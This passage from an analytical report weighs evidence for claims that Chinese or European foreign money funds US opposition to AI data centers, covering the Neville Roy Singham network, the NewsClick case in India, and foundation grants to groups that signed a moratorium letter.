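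Garimella (2026) doubts the Chinese explanation but does not think that money would solve the problem. In *Some thoughts on the AI data center backlash*, he argues that larger incentives make residents more suspicious. He attributes the opposition to distrust of technology companies, the small number of permanent jobs, and the rare power that ordinary people get from control over land and permits. He also believes that data centers had not raised electricity bills through 2024. He may be wrong, but this belief is consistent with his doubts about Chinese involvement, because Americans can be mistaken about their electricity bills without foreign influence.

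All these skeptics face the difficulty that investigators tend to find the clumsy operations, while a successful secret campaign would leave less to find. Masley acknowledges that the most effective Chinese operations may remain unknown. Still, someone who thinks a hidden campaign moved public opinion needs some evidence of it beyond the mere possibility.

### The accusation discredits lawful dissent

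Richards (2026), in *All Smokescreen, No Fire in Data Center Foreign Influence Claims*, explains why the accusation appeals to people who want to build data centers: "once tied to foreign influence, dissent becomes easier to dismiss." An official who hears that a neighborhood's water supply is at risk has to check it, but may see no need to if told that the complaint came from Beijing, even though the complaint is just as likely to be accurate.

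Kevin O'Leary, a Canadian investor and television personality, made a similar accusation against opponents of Stratos, a planned 40,000-acre data center campus he is backing in Box Elder County, Utah. After hundreds of people protested its approval in May, O'Leary said on Fox News that his team had found "two cells inside of Utah," the progressive nonprofit Alliance for a Better Utah and the political consultancy Elevate Strategies. He called protest organizers "proxies for the Chinese government." NPR reporters found from the nonprofit's tax filings that its revenue was about $200,000 in 2024, similar to earlier years, Michigan Public reported. On June 25 O'Leary said he had "no evidence" of Chinese funding for the groups or for the people he had named. Most of those people sued him for defamation, and Fox News broadcast a correction, according to Masley.

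O'Leary's accusation didn't save the original plan. He had already agreed to cut the project to a quarter of its size after the president of the Utah Senate raised concerns. The nonprofit made a mocking fundraising video with a hammer and sickle, and Masley thinks the episode inflamed the opposition. O'Leary made the accusation on national television within days of a protest and took weeks to withdraw it. Neither Cotton nor Lyman made his claims about Utah, so the retraction doesn't refute theirs.

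Groups that oppose data centers see the wider accusation the same way. Jim Walsh, policy director of Food & Water Watch, which organized the coalition letter to Congress, blamed the opposition on rising bills, water use, pollution and disruption to communities. His organization called the House Republicans' claims "disingenuous attacks" tied to Big Tech, Portuondo reported. Tim Donaghy, research director of Greenpeace USA, told Axios that corporations facing legitimate criticism always point to "outside agitators." Several groups named in BPI's report denied any Chinese funding or involvement when *The Washington Post* asked them. These groups have an interest in denying it, and a group with a secret backer would presumably deny it too. Elena Schlossberg, an activist in Northern Virginia, said that people all over the country ask her for help, which is a little more informative than a denial.

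Bethany Allen, a specialist in Chinese influence, wrote that reports like BPI's "delegitimize what are very obviously organic US movements," much as the Chinese government portrays Hong Kong's democracy protesters as stooges of America, according to ChinaTalk. After *The New York Times* investigated Singham in 2023, Critical China Scholars, a collective of academics, condemned the "red-baiting and spy-mongering" of politicians who took up the article. Their statement came before the fight over data centers and concerns the treatment of left-wing groups in general.

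Other critics fear what the police and prosecutors may do. In *Feds Target AI Critics As "Foreign Agents"*, the independent journalist Klippenstein (2026) connects Cotton's letter with a September notice in which the Justice Department warned of "criminal liability" for people who further a foreign power's goals. He argues that the real targets are "normal people" with no idea that the government has linked them to China. He concedes that the notice identifies no particular protests, but infers that it was meant for opponents of AI because it came two days after President Trump began posting about a conspiracy against data centers.

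Better evidence that some police already watch critics of AI comes from Philadelphia. In *Philly Cops Admit That They're Tracking "First Amendment Activity" Critical of AI*, Sledge and Biddle (2026) describe a law enforcement document they obtained, which shows that police there scan social media for posts opposing AI data centers. The article appeared nine days before Cotton sent his letter, so the letter can't have prompted the monitoring, though it could encourage more of it. *AI Seeks Government-Sanctioned Spying on Dissenters* (Boguslaw, 2026) describes a campaign by industry and advocacy groups to have AI designated as critical infrastructure, like dams and hospitals. The designation would make it easier for companies and federal agencies to share information about Americans. Boguslaw's unnamed sources expect it to lead mainly to more surveillance of critics, while its supporters defend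 it on security grounds.

Some of this criticism exaggerates the Republican position. A column in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) says Republicans believe that anyone who opposes data centers "must have been brainwashed by Chinese communist spies." Neither Cotton nor Guthrie has written that, and Cotton acknowledges that some concerns are valid. One reply to the civil-liberties argument as a whole is that requiring a group to name its foreign donors doesn't stop it from speaking, and the public would have a strong interest in knowing if Beijing really were paying for a campaign. The harm to dissent depends largely on how precisely officials make the accusation, because a claim about "a network of foreign actors" can cast suspicion on opponents who have never heard of Singham, while a documented payment casts it on the organization that received the money.

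### What agreement between groups can show

Lyman writes that "the convergence on a single policy outcome is already documented," and much of his case rests on that convergence. But agreement is evidence that someone directed it only to the extent that it would be surprising otherwise.

To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose an environmental group would have a 95 percent chance of opposing data centers if Beijing directed it and a 90 percent chance if nobody did. Learning that the group opposes them multiplies the odds of Chinese direction by 95/90, or about 1.06. Odds of 1 to 20 would become about 1 to 19, so the group's opposition is very weak evidence of Chinese direction. Now suppose the group published a passage from an unreleased Chinese government document, and that this would happen half the time under Chinese direction but only once in 200 cases otherwise. The same starting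 odds would rise a hundredfold, to 5 to 1.

Most of the agreement between American opponents of data centers and Chinese media is poor evidence that either influenced the other. An environmental group would probably object to a large new user of electricity whether or not a foreigner asked it to, and a Chinese newspaper would probably run stories about American problems even if no American activist read them. Both have reason to write about rising electricity bills, and they may also work from the same articles. Richards found that Chinese outlets were often repackaging reports from Reuters, *The New York Times* and *The Wall Street Journal*. In those cases, the arguments went from the United States to China.

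In *U.S. Public Opposes Data Center Construction, Is China to Blame Again?* (2026), the Chinese state newspaper Science and Technology Daily replied to Cotton that Americans oppose data centers mainly because of electricity prices. Food & Water Watch had said something close to this days earlier. But Masley, who wants more data centers built, also agrees with the newspaper that China is not behind the opposition, so such agreement does not show that China is directing someone.

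Disagreements between Beijing and the opponents of data centers are also evidence, and a search for convergence tends to miss them. Beijing objects strongly to American limits on exports of advanced chips. Yet the moratorium bill would ban exports of advanced computing hardware to countries without equivalent AI safeguards, presumably including China, as Masley points out. A bill written to please Beijing would be unlikely to contain that provision. The provision doesn't rule out Chinese influence on some of the bill's supporters, but it is hard to reconcile with Lyman's description of the bill as the endpoint of an influence campaign.

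Coordinated opposition is also not necessarily directed from abroad. Lyman contrasts "coordinated advocacy infrastructure" with "spontaneous grassroots opposition," but much of American politics is organized domestically. The coalition letter obviously took organizing, but unions and trade associations organize in the same way. The case for coordination within Singham's network is fairly strong, because *The New York Times* documented shared staff and offices and hundreds of cross-posted articles. That evidence does not address whether Beijing tells any of the groups what to do.

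Funding is better evidence of influence than shared views, but it is still ambiguous because donors usually choose groups that already share their aims. A campaign that follows a grant may therefore reflect the donor's choice of group rather than any influence over it. A spokeswoman for the Wyss Foundation said that it "was not involved" in the coalition letter and that its grants to groups behind the letter were "unrelated," according to the Washington Free Beacon's *Foreign Donors Fuel US Data Center Opposition, Records Show*. Even if that is true, a grant for one purpose can free up a group's other money to oppose data centers, which can make the campaign larger without giving the donor any control over it. To show control, an investigator would want further evidence, such as instructions from the donor, a contract for particular work, or a change in the group's position after the money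 arrived.

The other side makes the same mistake. Food & Water Watch ties the Republican accusations to Big Tech partly on the grounds that technology companies would benefit from them. Klippenstein's reading of the Justice Department notice depends on timing, as does Lyman's reading of the moratorium bill. These inferences may turn out to be right, but they are not a good substitute for documents.

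### Four questions

The disagreement comes down to four questions, and an answer to one doesn't settle the others.

Cotton writes that the Chinese government is the "ultimate paymaster" of Singham's network, but Singham could be spending the fortune he made from selling his company. The European foundations' money is foreign, but none of it is known to come from the Chinese state.

One question is whether anyone has acted covertly and, if so, on whose orders. A fake account traced to China could belong to the central government, a provincial contractor or someone seeking advertising revenue.

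Whether this foreign-linked activity changed what Americans thought or what local governments decided depends on what would have happened without it, which nobody can observe directly. Counting posts, or protests that a Singham-linked group attended, can't show whether it did.

The legal duty to register or notify the government depends on the relationship between the American and the foreigner. A group could have to register even if its campaign failed completely, and people who agree with Beijing but take no direction from it might not have to, even if their campaign was very effective. Lyman believes that public reporting about Singham's network already meets the threshold under FARA, and that the lack of charges reflects "a policy choice rather than an evidentiary gap." Klippenstein fears that prosecutors will stretch the law to reach people who merely hold opinions that Beijing likes.

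## Whether Chinese state money reaches the Singham network

Reporters have traced about $278 million to Neville Roy Singham, the American in Shanghai whose network Cotton says Beijing ultimately funds. Nobody has published evidence that any of that money came from the Chinese government. Singham sold a company for far more than $278 million, and in the payments reporters have found between his American groups and a Chinese media firm, the American groups paid the Chinese firm. But he gave through shell companies and a charitable fund that keeps its clients' names private, so outsiders can't see where all the money came from.

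### Singham and Thoughtworks

Singham held his political views long before he built his network. The FBI first investigated him in 1974 over his ties to groups it considered hostile to the United States, according to the Bitcoin Policy Institute (BPI). He later founded Thoughtworks, a software consultancy in Chicago. A former technical director there remembered him lecturing on Che Guevara, according to *A Global Web of Chinese Propaganda Leads to a U.S. Tech Mogul* (Hvistendahl, Fahrenthold and colleagues, 2023), the *New York Times* investigation that Cotton cites. Singham's associates told the reporters that he had long admired Maoism. A decade before he moved to China, he said the world could learn from how the country was governed.

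In February 2017 Singham married Jodie Evans, the co-founder of CodePink, and about six months later he sold Thoughtworks to a private equity firm for $785 million. His own share was smaller, after taxes and payments to any other shareholders. *Husband of Code Pink founder being investigated* (Lynch and Jacobs, 2026) reports that he moved his business operations to Shanghai at around the same time. He told Hvistendahl and colleagues that he had decided to "give away most of my money in my lifetime."

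Singham was already quietly funding left-wing causes while he ran Thoughtworks, so Beijing wouldn't have needed to pay him to support groups that defend China, though it could easily have thought him worth cultivating.

### From the sale to six nonprofits

The $278 million figure comes from *Red wealth, dark money*, part of a Fox News series published in March 2026. Fox News used tax records to trace the money that went to six US nonprofits between 2017 and 2023.

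| Nonprofit | Received directly | What it is |
|---|---|---|
| People's Support Foundation | $167.5 million | A private foundation, with Evans as president, that funds other groups |
| Justice and Education Fund | $68.7 million | A charity that passes money to other groups and media outlets |
| People's Forum | $22.4 million | An event space and organizing center in Manhattan |
| Tricontinental | $16.8 million | A think tank in Massachusetts |
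| CodePink | $1.3 million | An antiwar group |
| BreakThrough News | $1.1 million | A video news outlet |

The People's Support Foundation, the largest recipient, got all its money from two shell companies, which hold or move money but have no visible business. Mutod LLC, which used the address of a hotel in downtown Chicago, gave the foundation $160.2 million in 2017 and $3.8 million in 2018. Conceptions LLC, which shared an address with a FedEx store in Crystal Lake, Illinois, gave it another $3.5 million.

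Private foundations have to name their donors, so the companies' names are public. Delaware, where Mutod was registered, doesn't publish the names of such companies' owners, so the link to Singham is an inference, though a strong one. Mutod was formed on September 11, 2017, within weeks of the Thoughtworks sale, and before the end of the year it had given a large sum to a foundation run by Singham's wife. The timing is also the best evidence about where the money came from. More than half of the $278 million arrived in the few months after Singham sold his company, which suggests that the money was his own rather than Beijing's.

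Most of the rest came through a donor-advised fund at a charity affiliated with Goldman Sachs. The donor gives money to the charity, takes a tax deduction at once, and later recommends which nonprofits should receive it. The charity reports its grants but not which client recommended them. Fortune (2023) described a report by the Institute for Policy Studies, a left-wing think tank, that compared this secrecy to the use of shell companies to hide transfers between offshore accounts. (Evans is a trustee of the institute, according to Masley, and it once listed Singham among its donors.)

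Tax returns alone therefore couldn't tie the Goldman grants to Singham. For that link, Fox News relied on people familiar with the transactions, and a Goldman spokesman confirmed that the firm had "terminated" Singham's fund in February 2024. Several recipients have also named him as their donor. There is little reason to think that another Goldman client gave some of the money, though it is possible.

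Accounts of the network give several other totals:

- **$285 million** is the amount Singham put into the Goldman fund and the two shell companies, according to Nomani (2026), in *DOJ launches grand jury probe into Marxist mogul Neville Roy Singham's funding*. The $278 million is what came out and reached the six nonprofits. The difference may have gone to other recipients or stayed in the fund.
- **$401 million and $591 million** come from Fox News' *Shanghai sabotage* and include transfers within the network. A dollar that Mutod gave to the People's Support Foundation, and that the foundation passed to another group, counts twice.

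Nomani writes that Singham sent the $285 million "from his base in Shanghai." His location doesn't show that the money was Chinese, since he could have given away money he made in Chicago.

The money is hardest to trace after it leaves the first set of nonprofits. Between 2019 and 2024 the People's Support Foundation gave $73.7 million to two 501(c)(4) groups, the People's Welfare Association and the United Community Fund, according to White Collar Fraud's *Did the Singham Network Move 100 Million Abroad Through a Charity* (2026). The same website's *Did Tax-Deductible Charitable Dollars in the Singham Network Become Political Spending?* reports another $26 million from the Justice and Education Fund. Over those years the People's Welfare Association, which reported no employees, sent about $102 million abroad. It doesn't have to name the recipients, but the foundation would have to if it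 made the grants itself, according to InfluenceWatch, a conservative database of nonprofits.

The United Community Fund also reported $18.3 million in political spending. On these figures, the two groups spent at least $20 million more than the two charities gave them in the same period. Gifts made before 2019 could easily explain the difference, since the foundation received most of its money in 2017. But other donors could have contributed without appearing in the public returns.

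### What *The New York Times* found

Hvistendahl and colleagues used nonprofit and corporate filings, internal documents, and interviews with more than two dozen former employees of groups linked to Singham. Some of the groups didn't seem to exist as legal entities, so the reporters connected them to the network through website registrations and shared organizers.

Four nonprofits with UPS store mailboxes for addresses distributed much of the money. None of their public filings listed Singham as a donor or board member. "I do not control them," he wrote to the reporters, "although I have been known to share my opinions." But the bylaws of the largest, which Evans runs, let him fire her and the rest of the board, and former Thoughtworks employees founded the other three. The groups that received the money shared staff, offices and articles, and they interviewed each other's representatives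 without disclosing their ties. This is good evidence that Singham's groups work together and that he has more power over them than he admits.

The evidence on China shows personal ties and joint projects more than payments. Singham shares his Shanghai office with Maku Group, a Chinese media company whose stated goal is to "tell China's story well," a phrase commonly used for foreign propaganda. In 2021, Maku and Tricontinental agreed to work with a Shanghai university to tell that story in Chinese and English. In July 2023, Singham attended a Communist Party workshop on promoting the party abroad, where a photograph shows him taking notes.

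The reporters didn't find a payment from the Chinese state to Singham or his American nonprofits. The closest link they found was a YouTube show that one of the network's outlets was co-producing and Shanghai's propaganda department was partly financing. This connects the network to Chinese state money, but it doesn't establish that the state funds the People's Forum or CodePink.

The payments they did find between the network and Maku went from the network to Maku. One of the mailbox nonprofits sent Maku nearly $1.8 million. Fox News later put the total at $9.1 million, which three of the American nonprofits had sent in seven payments since 2021. The tax filings list the purpose as "production of online news program." American charities were thus helping to pay for pro-China media. That may be a good reason to question their tax exemptions, but it doesn't show that Beijing paid for American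 activism.

Some of the strongest testimony came from South Africa, where the People's Support Foundation sent $5.6 million to groups that run a political school, a news outlet and a small socialist party. A former member of the party said that questioning some of the Chinese government's behavior was "a no-no." Darryl Accone, an editor at the Singham-funded news site New Frame, resigned in 2022 over its soft coverage of China and Russia. In his letter, he blamed an "ideological directive emanating from above and outside New Frame," which could refer just as easily to Singham as to Beijing.

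CodePink's views changed too. In 2015 Evans demanded on Twitter that China stop its "brutal repression" of women who defended human rights. By 2023 she was defending the mass detention of Uyghurs, and when asked for a criticism of China, she could think only of its phone payment apps. About a quarter of CodePink's donations since 2017, more than $1.4 million, had come from two groups linked to her husband. The marriage and the money probably had something to do with the change, but they could have influenced it without any Chinese official being involved.

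### Replies from Singham and the groups

Singham denied belonging to, working for or taking orders from any government or political party. "I am solely guided by my beliefs, which are my long-held personal views," he told the *Times*. He gave no substantive answers about his ties to Chinese propaganda organizations, and his denial doesn't cover receiving Chinese money.

Vijay Prashad, Tricontinental's director, said it had never taken "funds or instructions from any government or political party." Evans said that CodePink had never taken government money and denied taking direction from her husband or any government. Three groups in total told the reporters that they had received no money or instructions from a foreign government or party. Most of the others declined to answer. These denials could be sincere even if Beijing were repaying Singham, because the groups might not know.

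The People's Forum has been open about its donor. In a December 2021 statement that BPI quotes, it called Singham "a Marxist comrade who sold his company" and said he had given most of his wealth to nonprofits. When Fox News asked the Chinese embassy in Washington about the network, a spokesman said he wasn't familiar with the case.

### The "ultimate paymaster"

The phrase "ultimate paymaster" comes from the Delhi Police's case against NewsClick, the Indian news site in Singham's network. The Justice and Education Fund sent the site $10.5 million between 2019 and 2023, according to Fox News. According to The Quint's *'Funded Maoists, Rioters'*, the Delhi Police opened the case under India's main anti-terrorism law on August 17, 2023, twelve days after the *Times* article. They arrested NewsClick's founder, the journalist Prabir Purkayastha, in October and filed a chargesheet of about 8,000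 pages the following March.

In India, a criminal case usually begins with a First Information Report, in which the police record an allegation. They write the chargesheet when they finish investigating, which is why Arunachal Times also calls it their "final report." A judge then decides whether there is enough evidence to frame formal charges before a trial can begin. A chargesheet has therefore passed fewer checks than an American indictment, which a grand jury normally has to approve. By using the phrase "judicially identified," BPI presents a police allegation as a court's finding.

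BPI also writes that the chargesheet "explicitly charged" the Chinese government with being the paymaster. The passage that Newslaundry's *‘Reporters given money to distribute among rioters’* (2024) quotes is less definite. It describes Singham's companies as a screen for activities carried out "apparently at the behest of, or for the benefit of" a paymaster within the Chinese state. The "apparently" makes the claim tentative, and the "or" leaves open that the activities benefited China without China having ordered them.

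The police relied mainly on emails between Purkayastha, Singham and others, according to The Tribune. They also listed 207 witnesses, eight of them with protected identities. In a chargesheet passage quoted by ThePrint, the police claim that the protected witnesses' evidence traces the money to the rulers of "a neighbouring country." Those witnesses' testimony would be important if they had seen bank records or arranged transfers, but no defense lawyer has yet cross-examined them at a trial. In the chargesheet, the police also accuse NewsClick of ties to Maoist insurgents and a Pakistani militant group, and of using Chinese funds to sustain riots and a national farmers' protest. NewsClick called the allegations "concocted and baseless" and an attempt to target its journalism.

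Indian courts have since ruled for NewsClick twice without deciding whether China funded it. In May 2024 the Supreme Court declared Purkayastha's arrest invalid because the police hadn't given him the grounds for it in writing before a judge ordered him held. He was freed, but the case continued.

The second ruling came on June 10, 2026, the same day as Cotton's letter. Scroll.in's *Delhi HC quashes FIR, ED case against 'NewsClick'* (2026) reported that the Delhi High Court threw out a separate police complaint about NewsClick's foreign funding, along with the related money-laundering case. The judge, Neena Bansal Krishna, called the proceedings a "gross abuse" of the law. According to Assam Times' *NewsClick verdict* (2026), the court noted that investigators had produced no incriminating material after years of work. The phrase "ultimate paymaster" comes from the terrorism case, which was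 still awaiting a trial date in March 2026, so *NewsClick verdict* goes too far in concluding that NewsClick's guilt is no longer the question. But the ruling is a reason for caution about Indian investigators' other claims about NewsClick's money.

The investigations Cotton may have had in mind don't show that Chinese state money reaches the network. The *Times* reporters he cites wrote that Indian authorities offered "no proof" when they raided NewsClick earlier and accused it of ties to the Chinese government. The House Ways and Means Committee's *Letter to Manolo De Los Santos* (2025), sent to the head of the People's Forum, cites public reporting to attribute more than $20 million of the group's money to Singham and Evans. In March 2026 the State Department wrote of "a donor network with connections to the Chinese Communist Party," but a donor can have connections to the party without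 getting money from it.

### Three explanations, and how to tell them apart

Singham may be spending his own money on causes he believes in. The sale gave him the means, his earlier politics suggest a motive, and the timing of the largest gifts fits. This is the best explanation of where the known money came from.

Singham may also be spending his own money while Chinese officials tell him, or his groups, what to do with it. The shared office, the party workshop and the joint projects make this plausible, but they are also consistent with him admiring the Chinese government and seeking out its propagandists because he likes their work. The public evidence can't settle whether Chinese officials direct the spending. Under the foreign-agent laws, that may matter more than where the money comes from.

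The remaining possibility is that the Chinese state is funding the network. It could do this without sending money to New York by repaying Singham in China, for example by giving one of his businesses an inflated contract. American tax returns would then show only his donations. In 2019 he started a consulting business with Chinese partners who co-own a media company with the city government of Tongren, in southwestern China. Groups in his network then published at least a dozen items about peasants there. That is an odd interest for an international socialist network, and it is worth investigating whether anyone paid for the coverage, though no reporter has found that anyone did.

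Fox News also found that by 2024 the People's Support Foundation held $410,484 in an investment vehicle tied to a partnership between Goldman Sachs and China's sovereign wealth fund. This was the foundation's own investment, and it was less than 0.25% of what the foundation had received from the shell companies. Fox News acknowledged that the records don't prove coordination or intent.

Bank records would be the best way to find out whether Beijing is paying. The statements of Mutod and the Goldman account should show whether the deposits came from the Thoughtworks sale, and Singham's own accounts should show whether large sums from China have reached him since. Investigators could also use these records to test the Indian police's theory. The Justice and Education Fund, which sent NewsClick the $10.5 million, got roughly 99 percent of its contributions in most years from the Goldman charity.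 If the $10.5 million was Beijing's, it probably had to pass through Singham's account there or replace money he had paid in.

Bank records wouldn't show whether Singham was acting on his own, because he could take instructions without being paid. To establish that he wasn't, investigators would need messages or contracts in which Chinese officials assigned work, approved drafts or complained about coverage. A sudden change in the groups' position just before Beijing announced a new policy would also be suspicious. A federal grand jury, which can demand bank records and messages, was reportedly investigating Singham by the summer of 2026, but prosecutors had filed no charges by late October, according to IANS's *US probes Singham-linked groups; funding in India, Europe protests under scanner* (2026).

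### What the network published on chips, AI and data centers

The "nearly five years" of material that BPI describes is mostly about chips, with only a little on data centers.

| Subject | Date | Publication | Argument |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | November 2021 | Tricontinental, *Big Tech and the Current Challenges Facing the Class Struggle* | The US uses China's dependence on foreign chips to hold back its progress |
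| Chips | April 2023 | Tricontinental, *You Are Reading This Thanks to Semiconductors* | US export controls are abusive and will backfire |
| Chips | March 27, 2026 | Tricontinental, *Breaking the Stranglehold* | China is overcoming US bans on AI chips |
| AI companies | March 27, 2026 | Peoples Dispatch, *Kill Chain* | Criticizes Anthropic's and Palantir's AI systems in an article on the war with Iran |
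| Data centers | January 2026 | CodePink, *The War Intervention* | Data centers harm health and the environment and serve a "new Cold War on China" |

The chip articles are close to Beijing's position. The 2023 newsletter, which Tricontinental produced with No Cold War, another group in the network, opens with a quotation from a Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson. Tricontinental's 2021 paper was about a dispute that was already well under way. According to the Washington Free Beacon, the Trump administration had cut off Huawei and ZTE, two Chinese technology companies, from chips made with American technology more than a year before the paper. BPI makes the paper sound prescient by noting that it came a year before the United States restricted AI chips.

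These articles argue for letting China buy chips, and a reader could fully agree with them and still support building a US data center nearby.

BPI also suggests that publishing two of the articles on the same day in March 2026 is a sign of coordinated messaging. The outlets belong to the same network, but one article was about Chinese chips and the other about the war in Iran, so the shared date adds very little evidence of coordination.

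CodePink's January article about data centers warned that "toxic chemicals are seeping into the lungs" of people who live nearby and blamed the centers for hearing loss, anxiety and "electronic pollution," according to the Washington Free Beacon. Opponents elsewhere make similar health complaints in less alarming terms. The talk of a cold war with China is more distinctive, so it would be easier to trace if it had spread to town meetings.

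BPI also points to *Liberation News*, which had been covering data centers and electricity bills since at least July 2025. It is the newspaper of the Party for Socialism and Liberation (PSL), which has joined some local campaigns against data centers. Whether the newspaper counts as part of Singham's network depends on how closely PSL is tied to it. PSL leaders hold posts at BreakThrough News and the People's Forum, and the party doesn't disclose its funding. But PSL split from another socialist party in 2004, long before the Thoughtworks sale, and Masley points out that even BPI's second report, which is about PSL's local organizing, doesn't find that Singham funds the party.

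## European foundation money and the federal moratorium bill

The $2 billion in Cotton's letter came from donors with ties to Switzerland, Britain and Denmark, and much of it paid for work on climate change. Americans for Public Trust (APT), the conservative watchdog that added up the grants, did not mention data centers in its February 2026 report or its testimony to Congress that month. The Bitcoin Policy Institute (BPI) connected the grants to data centers by pointing out that some recipients had signed the December 2025 coalition letter asking Congress for a national moratorium. But about half of the money that critics attribute to the letter's signatories went to national organizations that did not sign it.

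### How the total reached $2.65 billion

Americans for Public Trust (APT) first published a total in October 2025. It reviewed the annual reports and grant databases of five European charities and found almost $2 billion in grants to US groups, APT executive director Caitlin Sutherland told the House Ways and Means Committee (*Written Testimony of Americans for Public Trust*, 2026). In February 2026, APT's *Over $2.65 Billion in Foreign Money Influencing U.S. Politics* raised the total. Most of the increase came from adding a sixth source, Hansjörg Wyss, and the rest from a higher estimate for one of the original five.

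| Donor | Where the fortune came from | Given to US groups | Examples of what it funds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oak Foundation (Switzerland) | Alan Parker, duty-free shops | $753.4 million | Climate grantmakers, opponents of the Keystone XL oil pipeline |
| Wyss Foundation and Berger Action Fund | Hansjörg Wyss, medical implants | $673.6 million | Conservation, Democratic-aligned advocacy |
| Children's Investment Fund Foundation (Britain) | Chris Hohn, hedge fund | $638.2 million | Climate litigation, clean energy in China |
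| Quadrature Climate Foundation (Britain) | Two founders of a hedge fund | $532.5 million | Electric vehicles, climate research |
| KR Foundation (Denmark) | Not given by APT | $36.4 million | Campaigns against fossil fuel investment and advertising |
| Laudes Foundation (Switzerland) | The family that owns the clothing chain C&A | $19.2 million | Sustainability research, journalism |

BPI cited both reports but gave the total as "more than $2 billion," so Cotton's number is well below APT's figure at the time. Sutherland rounded APT's figure up to $2.7 billion at the hearing, according to the House Ways and Means Committee's *Six Key Moments* (2026). A later APT database covers 523 groups and more than $5 billion, The Center Square reported. These totals will keep rising as APT adds donors and years, even if foreign giving does not increase.

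The quarter of the $2.65 billion that came from Wyss is foreign only in a limited sense. Wyss is a Swiss citizen, but according to Masley he has lived in Wyoming for decades, and he gives through two US nonprofits.

The ClimateWorks Foundation in San Francisco received the most money from the other five donors, about $349 million. It funds environmental groups around the world, so some of what APT counts as funding for American groups presumably left the country again. Another $87 million went to Energy Foundation China, a US-registered charity that works on Chinese energy policy. The list also includes Oceana, which campaigns to protect the seas, and the Carter Center, according to a letter from state attorneys general to the Justice Department (Montana Department of Justice, 2026).

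Wyss's giving is more political. His Berger Action Fund gave about $278 million to the Sixteen Thirty Fund, a 501(c)(4) that finances Democratic causes. Sutherland testified that the Sixteen Thirty Fund has spent $130 million on ballot campaigns in 26 states. Foreign money can lawfully fund ballot campaigns this way, although nine states have banned the practice for state ballot measures since 2024. Many towns have voted on data centers, so a possible link deserves checking, but Sutherland didn't connect any of the spending to a data center vote.

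APT calls all of this "dark money," a poor description of grants it found in the donors' own publications. The term fits better once the Sixteen Thirty Fund or ClimateWorks mixes a grant with other people's money, because an outsider then usually can't tell which donor paid for a particular campaign. Sutherland acknowledged that such giving is legal, but she wants Congress to restrict it.

DeSmog's *Americans for Public Trust (APT)* describes the group as closely tied to Leonard Leo, the conservative activist who advised President Trump on judicial nominees. DeSmog opposes many of Leo's allies on climate policy. APT's politics probably had more influence on which donors it counted than on its sums, which anyone can check against the donors' records.

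### The $39 million

The American Energy Institute, a nonprofit that advocates for fossil fuels, published the figure most directly related to the data center dispute. It reported in April 2026 that 12 organizations opposing data centers had received more than $39 million from foreign donors. According to the Washington Free Beacon, APT compiled the data, so the two figures come from the same research and don't corroborate each other.

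The $39 million is about 1.5 percent of APT's full $2.65 billion, and it includes grants for every purpose, not just fighting data centers. Masley found that most of the donations were spread over ten years or more. Divided evenly among 12 groups over ten years, $39 million comes to $325,000 per group per year.

Several accounts present this money as backing for the coalition letter. In the Washington Examiner's *Foreign cash is sabotaging America in AI race against China* (2026), Jason Isaac, who runs the American Energy Institute, named Indivisible, 350.org and the Sierra Club as signatories. The Washington Free Beacon named the same three, and BPI also named 350.org. Food & Water Watch's *National Data Center Moratorium Now!* (2025) reproduces the letter with every signatory, and none of these national organizations is listed. The table compares the letter's signatories with the 11 of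 12 recipients named in the Washington Free Beacon's breakdown of the money.

| Recipient | Money from the foreign donors | Signed the letter? |
|---|---|---|
| 350.org | About $9.6 million | No, but eight local 350 groups did |
| Indivisible Project | $7.5 million | No, but Indivisible Scarsdale did |
| Global Alliance for Incinerator Alternatives | $6.4 million | Yes |
| Oil Change International | $5.9 million | Yes |
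| Americans for Financial Reform | $4.4 million | Yes |
| John Muir Project | $2.2 million | Yes |
| Sierra Club | $2.1 million | No |
| New York Communities for Change | $550,000 | Yes |
| Friends of the Earth | About $500,000 | Yes |
| Extinction Rebellion | $200,000 | Only its Portland, Oregon, chapter |
| Greenpeace USA | $50,000 | Yes |

The seven organizations that signed received about $20 million, roughly half of the total. BPI mentions "the Wyss-funded Greenpeace" without giving the amount, which was $50,000.

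Isaac may still be right that the national groups helped fight data centers. He writes that Sierra Club chapters have coached residents in at least six states on blocking zoning changes, and that Indivisible and the Sierra Club organized meetings and protests against a project in Indianapolis. National offices can also share money and staff with local groups. But opposing data centers in these ways wouldn't make the national groups signatories.

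To connect the grants to the campaign, a researcher would need to know when each donor gave the money and for what purpose. Some purposes are public. For example, KR gave 350.org more than $300,000 for "fossil fuel divestment campaigns" and another group almost $500,000 to work against fossil fuel advertising. APT's documents don't identify a grant for opposing data centers. A general grant could have paid for such work, but the $2.65 billion and $39 million figures don't show how much money went to it, or whether the groups would have acted differently without that money.

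The attorneys general make a stronger argument that donors control their grantees. Oak visits applicants and signs a letter with each grantee setting out the terms. The Children's Investment Fund Foundation (CIFF) requires an agreed budget and work plan. KR holds back the last 10 percent of a grant until it approves the final report and reserves the right to send consultants with "unlimited access to all information." The attorneys general consider terms like KR's "strong evidence of an agency relationship."

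Such terms give donors power over the projects they fund, but many American foundations impose similar terms, partly to prevent fraud. Reporting to KR on a divestment campaign doesn't mean a group needs KR's permission to oppose a data center. In their letter, which is about climate and energy policy, the attorneys general don't cite any instructions about data centers.

News coverage soon dropped the caveats. In *Left-Wing Foreign Billionaires Fund Groups Trying To Cripple AI Infrastructure*, the Daily Wire wrote that the movement itself had received the $39 million. The Center Square, whose story ran in local newspapers, placed the figure beside warnings about "communist China," though Masley notes that the American Energy Institute's report doesn't claim the money involves China. Isaac told The Center Square that opposition to data centers "is not organic or purely local."

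By May the figure had come up in a dispute in Cheyenne, Wyoming. Jean (2026) reported in *Some Claim Foreign 'Dark Money' Is Funding Anti-Data Center Sentiment Across U.S* that Matt Micheli, a former state Republican chairman, had cited the institute's study while looking for the source of misinformation on social media. Betsey Hale, head of a local economic development group, was suspicious of a full-page newspaper ad against data centers from "Citizens of Wyoming," an organization she couldn't find. She had reason to ask who paid for the ad, but a national list of grants to environmental groups can't show that. Heather Madrid, who was collecting signatures for a local moratorium, said foreign money probably existed somewhere, "but that's not what's happening here."

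### Do the European donors have links to China?

BPI tries to connect the European money to Beijing mainly through the Oak Foundation's grants related to the Belt and Road Initiative, China's program of building ports, railways and power plants abroad. Oak gave money to ClimateWorks, the World Wide Fund for Nature and the Global Environmental Institute, a Beijing nonprofit, for work on "greening" the program. The institute collaborates with the Chinese government and has trained officials. Oak's environment director, Kristian Parker, also sits on the ClimateWorks board. BPI calls all this "direct policy and financial ties to the People's Republic of China."

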